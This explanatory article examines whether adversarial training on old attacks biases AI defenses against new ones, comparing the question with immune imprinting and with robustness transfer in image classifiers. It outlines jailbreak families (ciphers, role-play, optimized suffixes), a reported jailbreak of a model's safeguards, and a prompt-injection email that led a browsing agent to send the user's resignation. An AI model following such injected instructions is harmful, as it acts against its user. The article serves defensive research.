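# Does adversarial training on past attacks bias AI defenses against new ones?

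## What would it mean for past attacks to bias a defense?

Adversarial training hardens machine-learning models against deliberate attack. Developers build inputs that make a model fail, pair them with the correct responses, and train the model on the pairs until it handles such inputs properly. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, and companies now use it on chatbots and on AI agents that browse the web. Developers can't train a model on attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it is less clear how much harm this limit does. Training on old attacks might leave a model no better prepared for new ones, or even worse prepared. The attacks a model is trained on first might also shape what it learns from later ones, much as a first influenza infection shapes a person's responses to later strains (immunologists call this immune imprinting). All of these possibilities are called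 "bias", but evidence for one can fail to support another.

### Two examples

An image classifier correctly labels a photograph "panda", but labels it "gibbon" after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints this example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The attack computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value slightly would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases it, all in a single step.

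The same attack can also be used to train a defense. On images of handwritten digits, a network misread 89.4% of the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on clean and attacked images in equal weight, regenerating the attacked images as the network changed, and the error fell to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on digits with random noise instead of the attack, and these still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked images, depending on the kind of noise. Training on noisy images gave almost no protection, so the network had to train on inputs aimed at its weak points.

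Chatbots have a different kind of failure called a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a prompting technique that got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company responded by training an improved safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, an example of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones). The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so a technique that works differently would need its own test.

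### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution these pairs come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker's change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make.

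The inner maximization in the formula is the attack, which finds the allowed change to a given picture that increases the model's loss the most. The outer minimization is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the average loss low even when every picture has been changed in this way. In practice, Mądry and colleagues attack the current network in many small steps, pulling the picture back inside $\mathcal{S}$ after each one, then adjust the parameters and attack again.

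If a network drives this loss close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool it, but this guarantee doesn't extend to changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues let $\mathcal{S}$ contain every change that doesn't alter any pixel's value by more than a fixed amount. Warping the picture or adding artificial snow can fall outside that set, and the objective doesn't account for such changes. In mathematical terms, the worry about past attacks is that a defender who knows only old attacks will include only those in $\mathcal{S}$.

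Language has no such well-defined set, so adversarial training uses a growing pool of examples instead. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), each round adds 200 newly attacked texts to the pool, all optimized against the current model. The model then trains on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data.

Defenders train on old attacks because those are the ones they have. Howe and colleagues note that developers often don't know beforehand which attacks their models will face. Some developers search for new attacks themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. It found, for example, an email that made the browsing agent send the user's resignation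 to the CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains updated agents on these discoveries and gives priority to the attacks that currently succeed. This may help developers find attacks before criminals do, but it doesn't remove the gap that *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) describes between the failures developers search for and the ones a model can show after release.

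### Attack families and how to score a defense

An attack family is a group of attacks that work the same way. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu et al., 2026) surveys the main families for language models. Some attackers frame the request as role-play, encode it in a cipher or translate it into another language. Others have a second language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt based on the target's replies, or use the target's gradients to optimize a string of text attached to the request.

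It takes judgment to decide where one family of attacks ends and the next begins. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested defenses on six jailbreak strategies, withholding a variant of each. For the cipher strategy, the defense saw examples in a Caesar cipher or in ASCII codes, and the withheld variant used Morse code. Morse code is new to the defense but works in the same way, so success against it shows generalization within a family. A harder test uses a held-out family, which developers keep out of training altogether. Claims about "unseen attacks" can refer to either a withheld variant or a held-out family.

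Two measures of robustness are common. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make the model fail. Howe and colleagues count only items that the model handled correctly before the attack, so that plain incompetence doesn't pass for vulnerability. If an attack never corrects an existing mistake, the two measures are then linked:

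$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

A classifier that is right on 90% of clean inputs and loses 20% of those to an attack has a robust accuracy of 72%.

Studies compute attack success rates in different ways, so the rates should be compared with care. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and another scored 0.31. The first method had 392 sampled responses per harmful request, and the second had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five attack families on seven language models and found that the ranking of the models also depended on how the evaluators measured success.

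### Three claims, three formulas

Let $R_B$ be a model's robustness to family B: its robust accuracy if it is a classifier, or one minus the attack success rate if it is a chatbot, with the requests and the number of tries held fixed. Suppose developers train the model on family A. Transfer is the change in robustness to B that results:

$$T_{A \to B} = R_B(\text{after training on } A) - R_B(\text{before training on } A)$$

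The formula adapts one from continual learning, the study of models that learn tasks in sequence. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defines forward transfer as a model's accuracy on a task just before it trains on that task, minus the accuracy of a randomly initialized network, averaged over tasks. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) allows any reference model as the baseline. For a defense, the natural baseline is the same model just before training on A, because the developer would otherwise have deployed that model.

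The mildest claim is that protection against past attacks doesn't carry over to new ones, so $T_{A \to B}$ is near zero, or positive but too small to be much use. Protection can carry over, however. Obidov and colleagues trained a small add-on to a frozen chatbot using 60 harmful prompts of three types and 60 harmless ones. They tested it on nine types of attack, six of them absent from training. On one model, OpenChat-3.5, the average rejection rate rose from 43% to 97%. That average includes the three familiar types, but if all nine count equally, the other six must have averaged at least about 96%.

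Negative transfer is a stronger claim:

$$T_{A \to B} < 0$$

In that case, training on A has left the model more vulnerable to B than it was before. Casper and colleagues found an example in an image classifier. After training against small pixel changes, most saved versions from most runs resisted a set of 18 unseen attacks less well than the original classifier did.

First-exposure bias concerns order, and a before-and-after comparison can't detect it. It takes two copies of one model. Both get the same examples and the same amount of computation, but one trains on A and then B while the other trains on B and then A. For any family F,

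$$O_F = R_F(A \text{ then } B) - R_F(B \text{ then } A)$$

Researchers would compute $O_F$ for A, for B, and for a third family C that neither copy trained on. If $O_A$ is positive and $O_B$ negative, each copy is strongest against the family it trained on first, as the comparison with influenza would predict. If the signs are reversed, each copy is strongest against the family it trained on last, which ordinary forgetting (the loss of robustness to an earlier attack after training on a later one) would produce. $O_C$ shows whether the order of old attacks changes robustness to a new one.

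Two conditions make this comparison difficult to run. First, a strict test has to fix the attack examples in advance. The usual training loop optimizes attacks against the current model, so reversing the order would change the examples. Second, the difference has to last. If a short period of identical further training erases it, the first exposure had no lasting effect.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. Each is the percentage of attacks from a family that a chatbot withstands.

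| Training | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| A only | 90 | 35 | 38 |
| B only | 40 | 85 | 36 |
| A, then B | 84 | 86 | 41 |
| B, then A | 87 | 83 | 40 |

Training on A raises robustness to B from 15 to 35, so transfer is +20 points. Protection against B is still poor, since 65 of every 100 attempts succeed. Without the starting score of 15, the 35 could be mistaken for evidence that training on old attacks had weakened the model against new ones. If the score had fallen to 10, transfer would be −5 points, which would be evidence of such weakening.

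Order has little effect here. $O_A$ is 84 − 87 = −3, $O_B$ is 86 − 83 = +3, and $O_C$ is +1. The signs of $O_A$ and $O_B$ suggest forgetting, if anything. If each figure rests on 500 separate test prompts, a 3-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could easily account for it, even before counting the variation between training runs.

### Why a low score against a new attack proves little

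In the same invented table, the model trained on A withstands 90% of A and 35% of B. Part of that 55-point gap may come from B being harder to defend against, rather than from training on the wrong attack. The model trained on B alone withstands 85% of B, so a good defense against B was possible, and the model trained on A fell 50 points short of it. If training on B had reached only 40%, a score of 35% would be close to the best possible.

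*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) builds this correction into a metric for image classifiers. The metric adds up a model's accuracy against an attack at six strengths, divides by the total for the best accuracy that adversarial training on that attack achieves at each strength, and multiplies by 100. On this metric, the invented model scores 41 against B (35 out of 85), and it would score 88 if the best accuracy were 40. The paper's real results resemble the worked example. An ordinary classifier averaged 14.0 over six attacks that were not used in training. Training against small pixel changes raised that average to 42.2 and produced a score of 82.6 on the trained attack. Transfer was clearly positive, but even after the correction for difficulty, protection was only about half as good as against the trained attack.

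Measurement can also create a gap. For chatbots, another model often judges whether an attack succeeded, and its judgments can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on exactly half of the attacks, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge undercounts successes on one system and overcounts them on the other, the measured success rates average 46% and 60%. Judging errors can also differ between attack families. For example, optimized gibberish may draw nonsense replies that a judge mistakes for compliance. The choice of requests matters too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker reports that breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Comparing two attack families on different kinds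 of requests would therefore mostly measure the difference between the requests.

Selection is harder to deal with, because attackers don't pick their methods at random. They turn to new attacks partly because the old ones stopped working. Kang and colleagues cite online advertisers who altered pixels in their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Peng and colleagues expect jailbreakers to modify a working prompt until it passes an updated defense. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes jailbreaks evolving to exploit previously unidentified weaknesses as models grew more robust.

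This can make training look harmful, as well as making it look like it fails to transfer. In another invented case, attackers try 100 methods, of which the original model blocks 50 and the trained model blocks 90. The attackers drop those 90 and spread the remaining ten, four of which the original model blocked. On these ten attacks the trained model scores 0% and the original 40%, so transfer looks like −40 points, although training made the model far more robust over the full hundred. The ten attacks are still a real danger to users, but that isn't evidence that training caused the danger.

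A fair test must therefore either choose attacks without regard to whether they beat the trained model, or let attackers search for new attacks against both models with equal effort. Jailbreaks that developers collect after a release usually meet neither condition.

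## What does immune imprinting show about first exposures?

The idea that a first influenza infection shapes the response to later strains dates to 1960, when the researcher Thomas Francis Jr. told the American Philosophical Society that adults who caught a new strain still made mostly antibodies suited to the strain of their childhood. Antibodies are proteins that bind to a virus, and some neutralize it by stopping it from infecting cells. Francis named his finding "original antigenic sin." An antigen is anything that provokes antibodies, such as a protein on the surface of a virus.

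Szuster-Ciesielska (2026), in *Immune Imprinting Across Respiratory Virus Infection, Vaccination, and Passive Immunization*, describes how researchers came to use "original antigenic sin" for a pattern of antibodies in the blood, its cause and the harm it supposedly did. The review uses the term only for the pattern, in which a person exposed to a later strain still has more antibody to the first strain than to the new one. The word "sin" suggests a defect, but blood tests alone can't establish one. Immune imprinting is a broader term for the tendency of later immune responses to favor features of the first related virus, whatever the effect on the person's health.

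Usage still varies. *First Impressions Matter* (King, Bryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the idea has widened to include all earlier exposures, not only the first. *Molecular fate-mapping of serum antibody responses to repeat immunization* (Schiepers, van ’t Wout and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition, limiting original antigenic sin to cases where the old response actively suppresses a new one. This condition is useful because antibodies to the first strain could dominate without suppressing anything, since they formed earlier and every later infection has boosted them again. A model could likewise be strongest against its first attack only because it has trained on that attack the longest.

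### From the first infection to the second

B cells make antibodies, and each B cell makes one version. Immunologists call a B cell naive until it meets something its antibody fits. In a first infection, naive cells whose antibodies fit a small patch of the virus (an epitope) start to divide. Many enter germinal centers, temporary sites in the lymph nodes where B cells mutate their antibody genes and compete for limited antigen and for help from T cells. The cells that bind best divide again. Over many rounds, this process produces plasma cells, which secrete antibodies, and memory B cells, which persist and respond if the antigen returns.

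In mouse experiments reported by Szuster-Ciesielska, germinal centers released memory cells mostly early on, with few mutations and a fairly broad fit. Long-lived plasma cells came later, with many mutations and a close fit to the original antigen. So the antibodies that stay in the blood for years are specialized for that antigen, while the memory cells have more room to adapt.

When a related virus arrives, the memory cells react first. *Mechanisms Underlying the Induction of Immunological Imprinting by RNA Viruses and Intervention* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory cells turn into antibody-producing cells within three to five days, while naive cells need seven to ten. By then the memory cells have used up much of the antigen and the T-cell help. They recognize only the epitopes that the new virus shares with the old one, so the early response targets those.

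The antibodies already in the blood are a second obstacle. They bind to the familiar epitopes and cover them, so naive B cells can't reach those epitopes to respond to them. Antibodies are also bulky, so one bound next to a new epitope may block that too.

But antibodies that cover familiar epitopes can also help a new response. B cells that recognize other epitopes then face less competition, and the response can shift toward epitopes it neglected before. Which effect is stronger depends on the antibodies. Torresi and Edeling (2024), in *Immune imprinting of SARS-CoV-2 responses*, cite evidence that plentiful, tightly binding antibodies aimed at a few epitopes keep matching naive cells out of germinal centers, while broad, weakly binding ones bring them in. They also describe how a third dose of the original COVID-19 vaccine improved neutralization of the Omicron variant, though a second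 dose hadn't. Existing antibodies had covered epitopes that are mutated in Omicron, which pushed the response toward epitopes that Omicron still shares with the original virus.

The shift can also produce few useful antibodies. Szuster-Ciesielska describes a study of people who received two potent laboratory-made antibodies against the coronavirus before they were vaccinated. The researchers later recovered 77 antibodies from these people's memory cells, and only one neutralized the virus. We therefore can't tell from the mechanism alone whether a first exposure will help or hinder the next response.

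### Tracing antibodies to their origin

An ordinary blood test can't tell whether an antibody comes from an old line of B cells or a new one. Schiepers and colleagues bred mice in which it can. Every antibody in these mice carries a small chemical tag called Flag. If the mouse receives the drug tamoxifen, B cells that are in a germinal center at the time permanently switch to a different tag, Strep. The researchers gave the drug 4, 8 and 12 days after the first dose of a vaccine. From then on, antibodies from the first group of cells and all their descendants carried Strep, and antibodies from cells recruited later carried Flag. With $S$ and $F$ as the measured levels of each, the share due to the first group is

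$$\text{primary addiction index} = 100 \times \frac{S}{S+F}$$

When the mice received the same antigen again, the index averaged 95 two weeks after the first booster and 97 two weeks after the second. To test whether a head start alone could explain these figures, the team gave one group of mice three doses of an mRNA vaccine against the original coronavirus and another group only the last two. The mice that had all three doses made 55 times less antibody from newly recruited cells, which shows that the first dose strongly suppressed their response.

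It probably did those mice little harm, though, because the old antibodies fitted an antigen that hadn't changed. A defense against new threats has to deal with antigens that are different, so the researchers also tested pairs of differing influenza strains. They found that suppression weakened as the strains grew less alike. One pair, from 1934 and 1947, had figured in the original work on antigenic sin, and the strains' main surface proteins share 90% of their amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Mice infected with the older strain and then boosted with the newer protein made only 3.8 times less new antibody than mice without the earlier infection. In another pair, with 80% of amino acids in common, newly recruited cells supplied up to 80% of the antibody to the later strain.

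The same team then gave mice the original coronavirus vaccine followed by two doses matched to Omicron BA.1. On average, 73% of the antibody that bound the key part of the BA.1 spike still came from the first group of cells. Unit for unit, however, the remaining, new antibodies neutralized BA.1 seven times as well as the old ones, and they accounted for about 80% of the advantage these mice had over mice boosted with the original vaccine. In the three mice whose binding sites could be mapped clearly, the old antibodies attached to parts of the protein that BA.1 had kept, and the new ones favored parts that had mutated, which is the pattern covering would produce. The first exposure therefore appeared to dominate the response when measured by the amount of antibody, but not when measured by neutralization.

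These were small groups of laboratory mice, four to twelve in most comparisons, and none had a lifetime of earlier infections. Mice also differ from people in how they use germinal centers. Mesin, Schiepers and colleagues (2020), in *Restricted Clonality and Limited Germinal Center Reentry Characterize Memory B Cell Reactivation*, found that few memory cells return to them after a booster in mice; in people, more seem to return.

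The human evidence comes from studies in which researchers sampled cells from volunteers' lymph nodes with a fine needle after COVID-19 boosters. Szuster-Ciesielska reviews two of these studies. In one, by Alsoussi and colleagues, people received either the original vaccine again or one matched to the Beta and Delta variants. Their germinal centers then held mostly descendants of B cells that earlier doses had recruited. A booster containing only BA.1 did recruit new B cells against epitopes specific to BA.1, but these cells were rare.

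Malladi and colleagues sampled people after a booster that combined the original strain with Omicron BA.4-5. Of the B cell families in the germinal centers, 77.8% made antibodies that bound the spike protein, and 37.8% of those targeted the part that attaches to human cells. The 77.8% includes all spike-binding families, not only those recalled from memory. One antibody neutralized every variant tested, including XEC, a much later one. It came from an old line of cells that had kept mutating after the booster. An imprinted response can evidently keep adapting, at least where the new virus still resembles the old one enough for memory cells to recognize it.

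### Birth year and bird flu

Antibody levels are only an indirect measure of protection. The best evidence on who falls ill comes from H5N1 and H7N9, two bird influenza viruses that sometimes infect people. The H stands for hemagglutinin, the protein the virus uses to attach to cells. Hemagglutinins fall into two groups. Group 1 includes H1, H2 and H5, and group 2 includes H3 and H7. From 1918 to 1968, the influenza that circulated among people belonged to group 1. An H3 virus replaced it in 1968, and H1 and H3 viruses have circulated together since 1977.

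Gostic, Ambrose and colleagues (2016), in *Potent Protection against H5N1 and H7N9 Influenza via Childhood Hemagglutinin Imprinting*, used this history to ask whether a person's first influenza virus affects the risk from bird flu decades later. Nobody records a child's first influenza infection, so it has to be inferred from the year of birth. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Birth imprinting effects on the antibody responses of H7N9 patients from 2013-2018*, give a simple version of the calculation:

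$$p_v = \sum_{u=1}^{12} 0.28\,(1-0.28)^{u-1} f_{v,u}$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that a person's first influenza infection was with subtype $v$, and $f_{v,u}$ is that subtype's share of influenza infections in year $u$ of the person's childhood. The formula assumes that a child who has not yet had influenza has a 28% chance of catching it each year. At that rate, about 81% of children have had it by the end of their fifth year, so the viruses circulating in the first few years affect $p_v$ most.

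Gostic and colleagues collected 835 human cases of H5N1 from six countries and 680 of H7N9 from China. They used population figures and inferred first infections to predict how the cases would be spread across birth years. The predictions were close, though they were not fitted to the case data. People born before 1968 had fewer severe H5N1 cases and more H7N9 cases than expected from their share of the population, while people born later showed the reverse pattern. The team then compared statistical models that also accounted for contact with poultry, frailty at certain ages and another viral protein. A first infection from the matching group reduced the risk of severe disease by 75% for H5N1 (95% confidence interval 65 to 82) and by 76% for H7N9 (67 to 82). It reduced the risk of death by about 80%.

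Two details suggest that birth year, rather than age, explains the pattern. In Egypt, which had cases throughout a decade, later patients were older but came from the same birth years. H7N9 cases were also more common among people born around 1977 and 2009, when H1 viruses surged and more children would have first met a flu virus from a different group than H7N9.

This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on first-exposure bias. People born before 1968 were exposed to group 1 first and then, probably several times, to H3N2. Those decades of later exposure didn't give them the protection against H7N9 that younger people had, many of whom were exposed to the same two groups in the opposite order. But the first exposure also came in early childhood, so the data can't separate the effect of exposure order from the effect of age at exposure. The two generations also differ in how often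 they were exposed to each group. And since most recorded cases were severe or fatal, the study measures protection against serious illness and provides little evidence about infection itself.

Researchers have since looked for the antibodies behind this pattern, with mixed results. ESWI's *Immune history shapes human antibody responses to H5N1 influenza viruses* reports on a study of 157 people born between 1927 and 2016, which found that antibody levels against H5N1 followed birth year more closely than age. *Pre-existing systemic and nasal antibodies against avian H5 influenza A viruses vary* (Edler, Selva and colleagues, 2026) tested 144 people who had no known contact with bird flu. Those born before 1957, whose first virus was most likely H1, had the most antibody against H5. Antibody against H7 was low in every generation, so these results don't explain the H7 half of Gostic's pattern.

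In a second group of 39 people, Edler and colleagues found that only five had blood that neutralized a live H5 virus, and the effect was weak. They also found no difference between generations in the number of H5-specific memory B cells, although with 13 people in each group they could have detected only a large difference. Birth year predicts who gets severely ill, but no one can yet fully explain why. The protection may come from antibodies that act in some other way, or from T cells.

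Lin, Guan and colleagues studied patients with severe H7N9 infections and analyzed the twelve who survived. Antibodies that block the virus's attachment rose at least fourfold in all five patients whose first flu virus was probably either H3 or H1, but in only one of the three who probably met H2 first and one of the four who probably met H1 first. The H2 patients had broadly reactive antibodies from the earliest samples and little of the antibody class that marks a new response. Their immune systems seem to have recalled old responses instead of learning new ones. With only three to five patients per group, this finding needs follow-up and can't show which response served the patients better.

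### Repeated exposure to the new virus

Yisimayi, Song and colleagues (2023) studied how Omicron exposure can weaken an imprint in *Repeated Omicron exposures override ancestral SARS-CoV-2 immune imprinting*. They gave mice two doses of a vaccine made from the original virus, then one booster with the spike of a later variant. Afterwards, the mice's blood neutralized an early strain better than the variant in the booster. For XBB, a variant far from the original, these mice had weaker neutralization than mice given only a single dose of XBB. Waiting three or six months before the booster, instead of one, made no significant difference for the more distant variants.

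A second booster sharply increased neutralization of the new variants and narrowed the gap between old and new strains, especially when the boosters were three months apart. With protein boosters a month apart, primed mice still neutralized the variant less well than mice that had received only two doses of the variant vaccine. Two mRNA boosters, which provoke a stronger response, brought primed mice to about the same level.

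People showed a similar change. Among vaccinated people who had caught Omicron once, about 20% of the sampled antibodies that bound Omicron were specific to it, and the rest also bound the original virus. After a second Omicron infection, the Omicron-specific share was around 50%. More than half of the antibodies from people infected once with a later Omicron strain bound epitopes where binding does little to stop the virus, but after reinfection that share fell to about 20%. Some of the change came with time alone, since the Omicron-specific share had already grown eight months after one infection.

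The word "override" in the paper's title seems too strong, because the first exposure still affected the response. People who had caught Omicron twice without being vaccinated had a larger share of Omicron-specific antibodies than the vaccinated group. The vaccinated volunteers had received inactivated-virus vaccines, and Yisimayi and colleagues cite other studies in which people with mRNA vaccines still made few Omicron-specific antibodies after two Omicron exposures. Szuster-Ciesielska likewise describes an XBB.1.5 booster that mainly recalled memory cells from the original vaccine, even in people who had met Omicron several times. Imprinting can also occur without vaccination. *SARS-CoV-2 Omicron infection reveals imprinted antibody responses in the absence of vaccination* reports the same bias toward the original virus in unvaccinated Nigerians who later caught Omicron.

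Some of the vaccinated people in Yisimayi's data had first caught BA.1 and others BA.2, two early forms of Omicron. Both groups then caught the same later strains, but their antibodies concentrated on different epitopes. When the researchers built artificial variants of XBB.1.5, a mutation that helped the virus evade the BA.2 group's antibodies had little effect on the BA.1 group's, while other mutations largely evaded the BA.1 group's. The groups had only 26 and 19 people, and nobody assigned them to their infections at random. Still, sharing their latest exposure hadn't made the two groups alike, and the difference would matter to an attacker choosing a mutation.

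### Memory and bias

Szuster-Ciesielska argues that the bird flu results show the benefit of cross-reactive memory, not of imprinting. A childhood infection leaves cells and antibodies that also recognize related viruses, and this memory can clearly save lives. Imprinting is a further property of the response, a bias toward the first virus. To show that the bias itself helps, researchers would have to compare people who have it with people who have equally good memory without it. No study has done this, and it is hard to see how one could.

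Training on an old attack can likewise make a model more robust to a new one, but less robust than if it had trained on the new one first. In the earlier worked example, training on family A raised the chatbot's robustness to family B from 15% to 35%. Suppose order mattered more than it did there, so that training on A and then B brought robustness to B to 70%, while training on B and then A brought it to 85%. Starting with A would leave the chatbot 15 points less robust to B, but a developer who saw only the rise from 15% to 70% would conclude that it had done no harm. Developers can also make a comparison that immunologists lack, by training a third copy on A and B shuffled together so that it learns from both and neither comes first.

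Most of the evidence on imprinting concerns learning a new threat badly, which is different from being worse off than before. The 55-fold suppression in mice comes from comparing animals that had an earlier dose with animals that hadn't, after both had received the later ones. For a defense, the equivalent is comparing a model trained on A and then B with one trained on B alone. The suppression therefore isn't evidence of negative transfer. Szuster-Ciesielska cites a review of influenza research up to 2017 that found no consistent evidence that people with earlier immunity are easier to infect than people with none.

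Repeated influenza vaccination may reduce the current vaccine's effectiveness. In Canada's 2014–15 season, the vaccine was the same as the year before, but the virus had drifted away from it. Szuster-Ciesielska reports that vaccine effectiveness was 65% in people vaccinated only that season and −33% in people vaccinated in both seasons, meaning the latter group fell ill more often than unvaccinated people. But this is one season, and people who get vaccinated every year may differ from those who don't. In a review that pooled 41 studies, vaccination in both seasons lowered effectiveness by 18 percentage points for H3N2 and by 7 to 9 points for the other types, but people vaccinated twice were still better protected than unvaccinated people.

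A first exposure did cause clear harm in a 1966 trial of a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infection in infants. The makers had inactivated the virus with formalin, which distorted one of its surface proteins. The infants made antibodies that bound the protein without neutralizing the virus, along with a damaging T-cell response. When they later caught the real virus, they were hospitalized several times as often as unvaccinated infants, and two died. The harm came from the immune response the infants learned and had little to do with the vaccine coming first. A model could likewise learn a bad response from poorly made attacks, and reversing the order of training wouldn't necessarily fix it.

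### Three predictions for a trained defense

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the idea of memory from the immune system, but not imprinting. RAILS, a defense for image classifiers that Ren Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, imitates the way B cells multiply and mutate. For each image, it makes altered copies of similar training examples, keeps the closest matches and uses their labels to classify the image. It also stores some of the copies as memory for later attacks. Wang and colleagues tested RAILS against several kinds of attack, but they didn't compare copies of the system trained on the same attacks in opposite orders, so their results don't show whether the first attack leaves a bias.

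There are good reasons to doubt that imprinting would carry over to neural networks. Memory B cells are separate cells, and a new infection can recruit some without altering the others. A neural network stores what it learns about all attacks in the same parameters, so later training can overwrite earlier training, which favors forgetting rather than imprinting. But something like the covering of epitopes might still occur. If a model already refuses a new jailbreak because part of it looks familiar, its error on that example is small, and it learns little about the new part from training on it. We can't tell from the immune evidence which of these effects to expect, but we can use it to choose what to measure.

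**Protection falls with distance from the first attack.** Gostic and colleagues found protection within a hemagglutinin group but none across groups, and Omicron variants further from the original virus were harder for vaccinated people to neutralize. Visible differences don't always reflect the relevant distance. H1 and H5 differ in the parts most antibodies target, but the stems of their hemagglutinins are alike. Similarly, two jailbreaks could share almost no words and still work in the same way. Immunologists measure distance by how much neutralizing power is lost between strains. If researchers measured the distance between attacks by how much protection a defense loses, the prediction that protection falls with distance would be true by definition. They therefore need to choose their measure before they examine the defense they are testing. Even then, confirming the prediction would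 be weak evidence for imprinting, because any system that generalizes from examples should do better on similar ones.

How well a defense learns the new attack may follow a different curve. If the new attack is very similar to the old one, the old protection is enough, and if it is very different, the old training may not interfere. The old training could interfere with learning attacks between these extremes. Szuster-Ciesielska describes a model of T-cell responses in which the second response is weakest when old memory fits the new antigen moderately well. Another model, fitted to vaccination experiments in mice, has a "pitfall" zone where existing immunity suppresses the response to an updated vaccine. An experiment that used only near and distant attacks could miss such a zone.

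**The first attack's influence survives later training.** Only this prediction of the three would distinguish imprinting from ordinary learning. In people, the first influenza virus still affected the risk from bird flu after decades of other infections. In mice, a fourth dose more than four months after the third still drew mainly on the first group of cells. For a model, the test is whether copies trained in opposite orders still differ after identical further training. Average robustness may not reveal a difference. The BA.1 and BA.2 groups differed mainly in which mutations evaded their immunity, so the copies should also be tested on a range of new attacks and scored separately on each.

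**Repeated exposure to the new attack weakens the bias.** One Omicron exposure mostly recalled old immune responses, while a second greatly increased the new ones. To test for the same effect in AI, a developer could compare a model that trained on the old attack first with one that has had the same amount of training on the new attack only. Improvement alone wouldn't show that the bias had weakened, because more training on a new attack normally improves a defense against it. In Yisimayi's mice, the equivalent gap was wide after one booster, narrower after two protein boosters and roughly closed after two mRNA boosters. If it closes as quickly in a model, the first attack has only delayed the defense, and a few more rounds of training can make up the loss.

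## Does training an image classifier against one attack protect it from others?

Transfer is easiest to measure in image classifiers. Researchers can train dozens of copies of one network, each against a different attack, and test every copy against every attack. They can also measure exactly how much an attack changes a picture, which is much harder for a jailbreak.

### Ways to alter an image

A computer stores a color picture as a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 of them. Many attacks add a change $\delta_i$ to each number $i$ and differ only in which total they limit:

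$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

An $L_\infty$ attack limits the largest single change, so the attacker usually changes every number a little. An $L_1$ attack limits the sum of the changes, so the attacker can concentrate them in a few numbers. With an $L_1$ budget of 76,500, an attacker can move 300 numbers from 0 to 255, or every number by about half a unit. An $L_2$ attack falls in between, because squaring makes large changes use up disproportionately more of the budget without ruling them out.

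An elastic attack distorts a picture as if it were printed on rubber, shifting neighboring pixels together instead of recoloring them. Shifting a sharp edge by two pixels hardly changes what a person sees, but it can change the pixel values along the edge by far more than an $L_\infty$ limit would allow.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran an early systematic test of transfer between these attacks. They used the three attacks above, elastic bending, and an attack on the values stored in a JPEG file, each at six or seven strengths, for a total of 32 attacks. They trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 categories from the photograph collection ImageNet. Each copy trained only on attacked pictures, at random strengths up to a maximum set for that copy. The test attacks searched longer than the training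 attacks, usually for 50 steps instead of 10, so that a copy couldn't score well just because an attack had stopped too early.

### Matching the strength of attacks

An $L_\infty$ budget of 8, an $L_2$ budget of 1,200 and an elastic budget of 4 are in different units, so comparing the numbers doesn't reveal which attack is harder to resist. If a researcher tests a network on a weak version of the attack it trained on and a strong version of another, robustness will seem not to transfer, even if it does.

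Kang and colleagues demonstrated this by leaving out some of their results. They dropped the weak versions of the $L_1$, elastic and JPEG attacks and the strong versions of the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks. In the remaining results, training on other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against elastic attacks. In the full results, such training worked well against weak elastic attacks.

They therefore recommend testing each attack over a range of strengths. The weakest setting should leave a network trained against the attack about as accurate as an ordinary network is on clean pictures. The strongest should greatly reduce the accuracy of even a network trained against the attack, or else confuse people.

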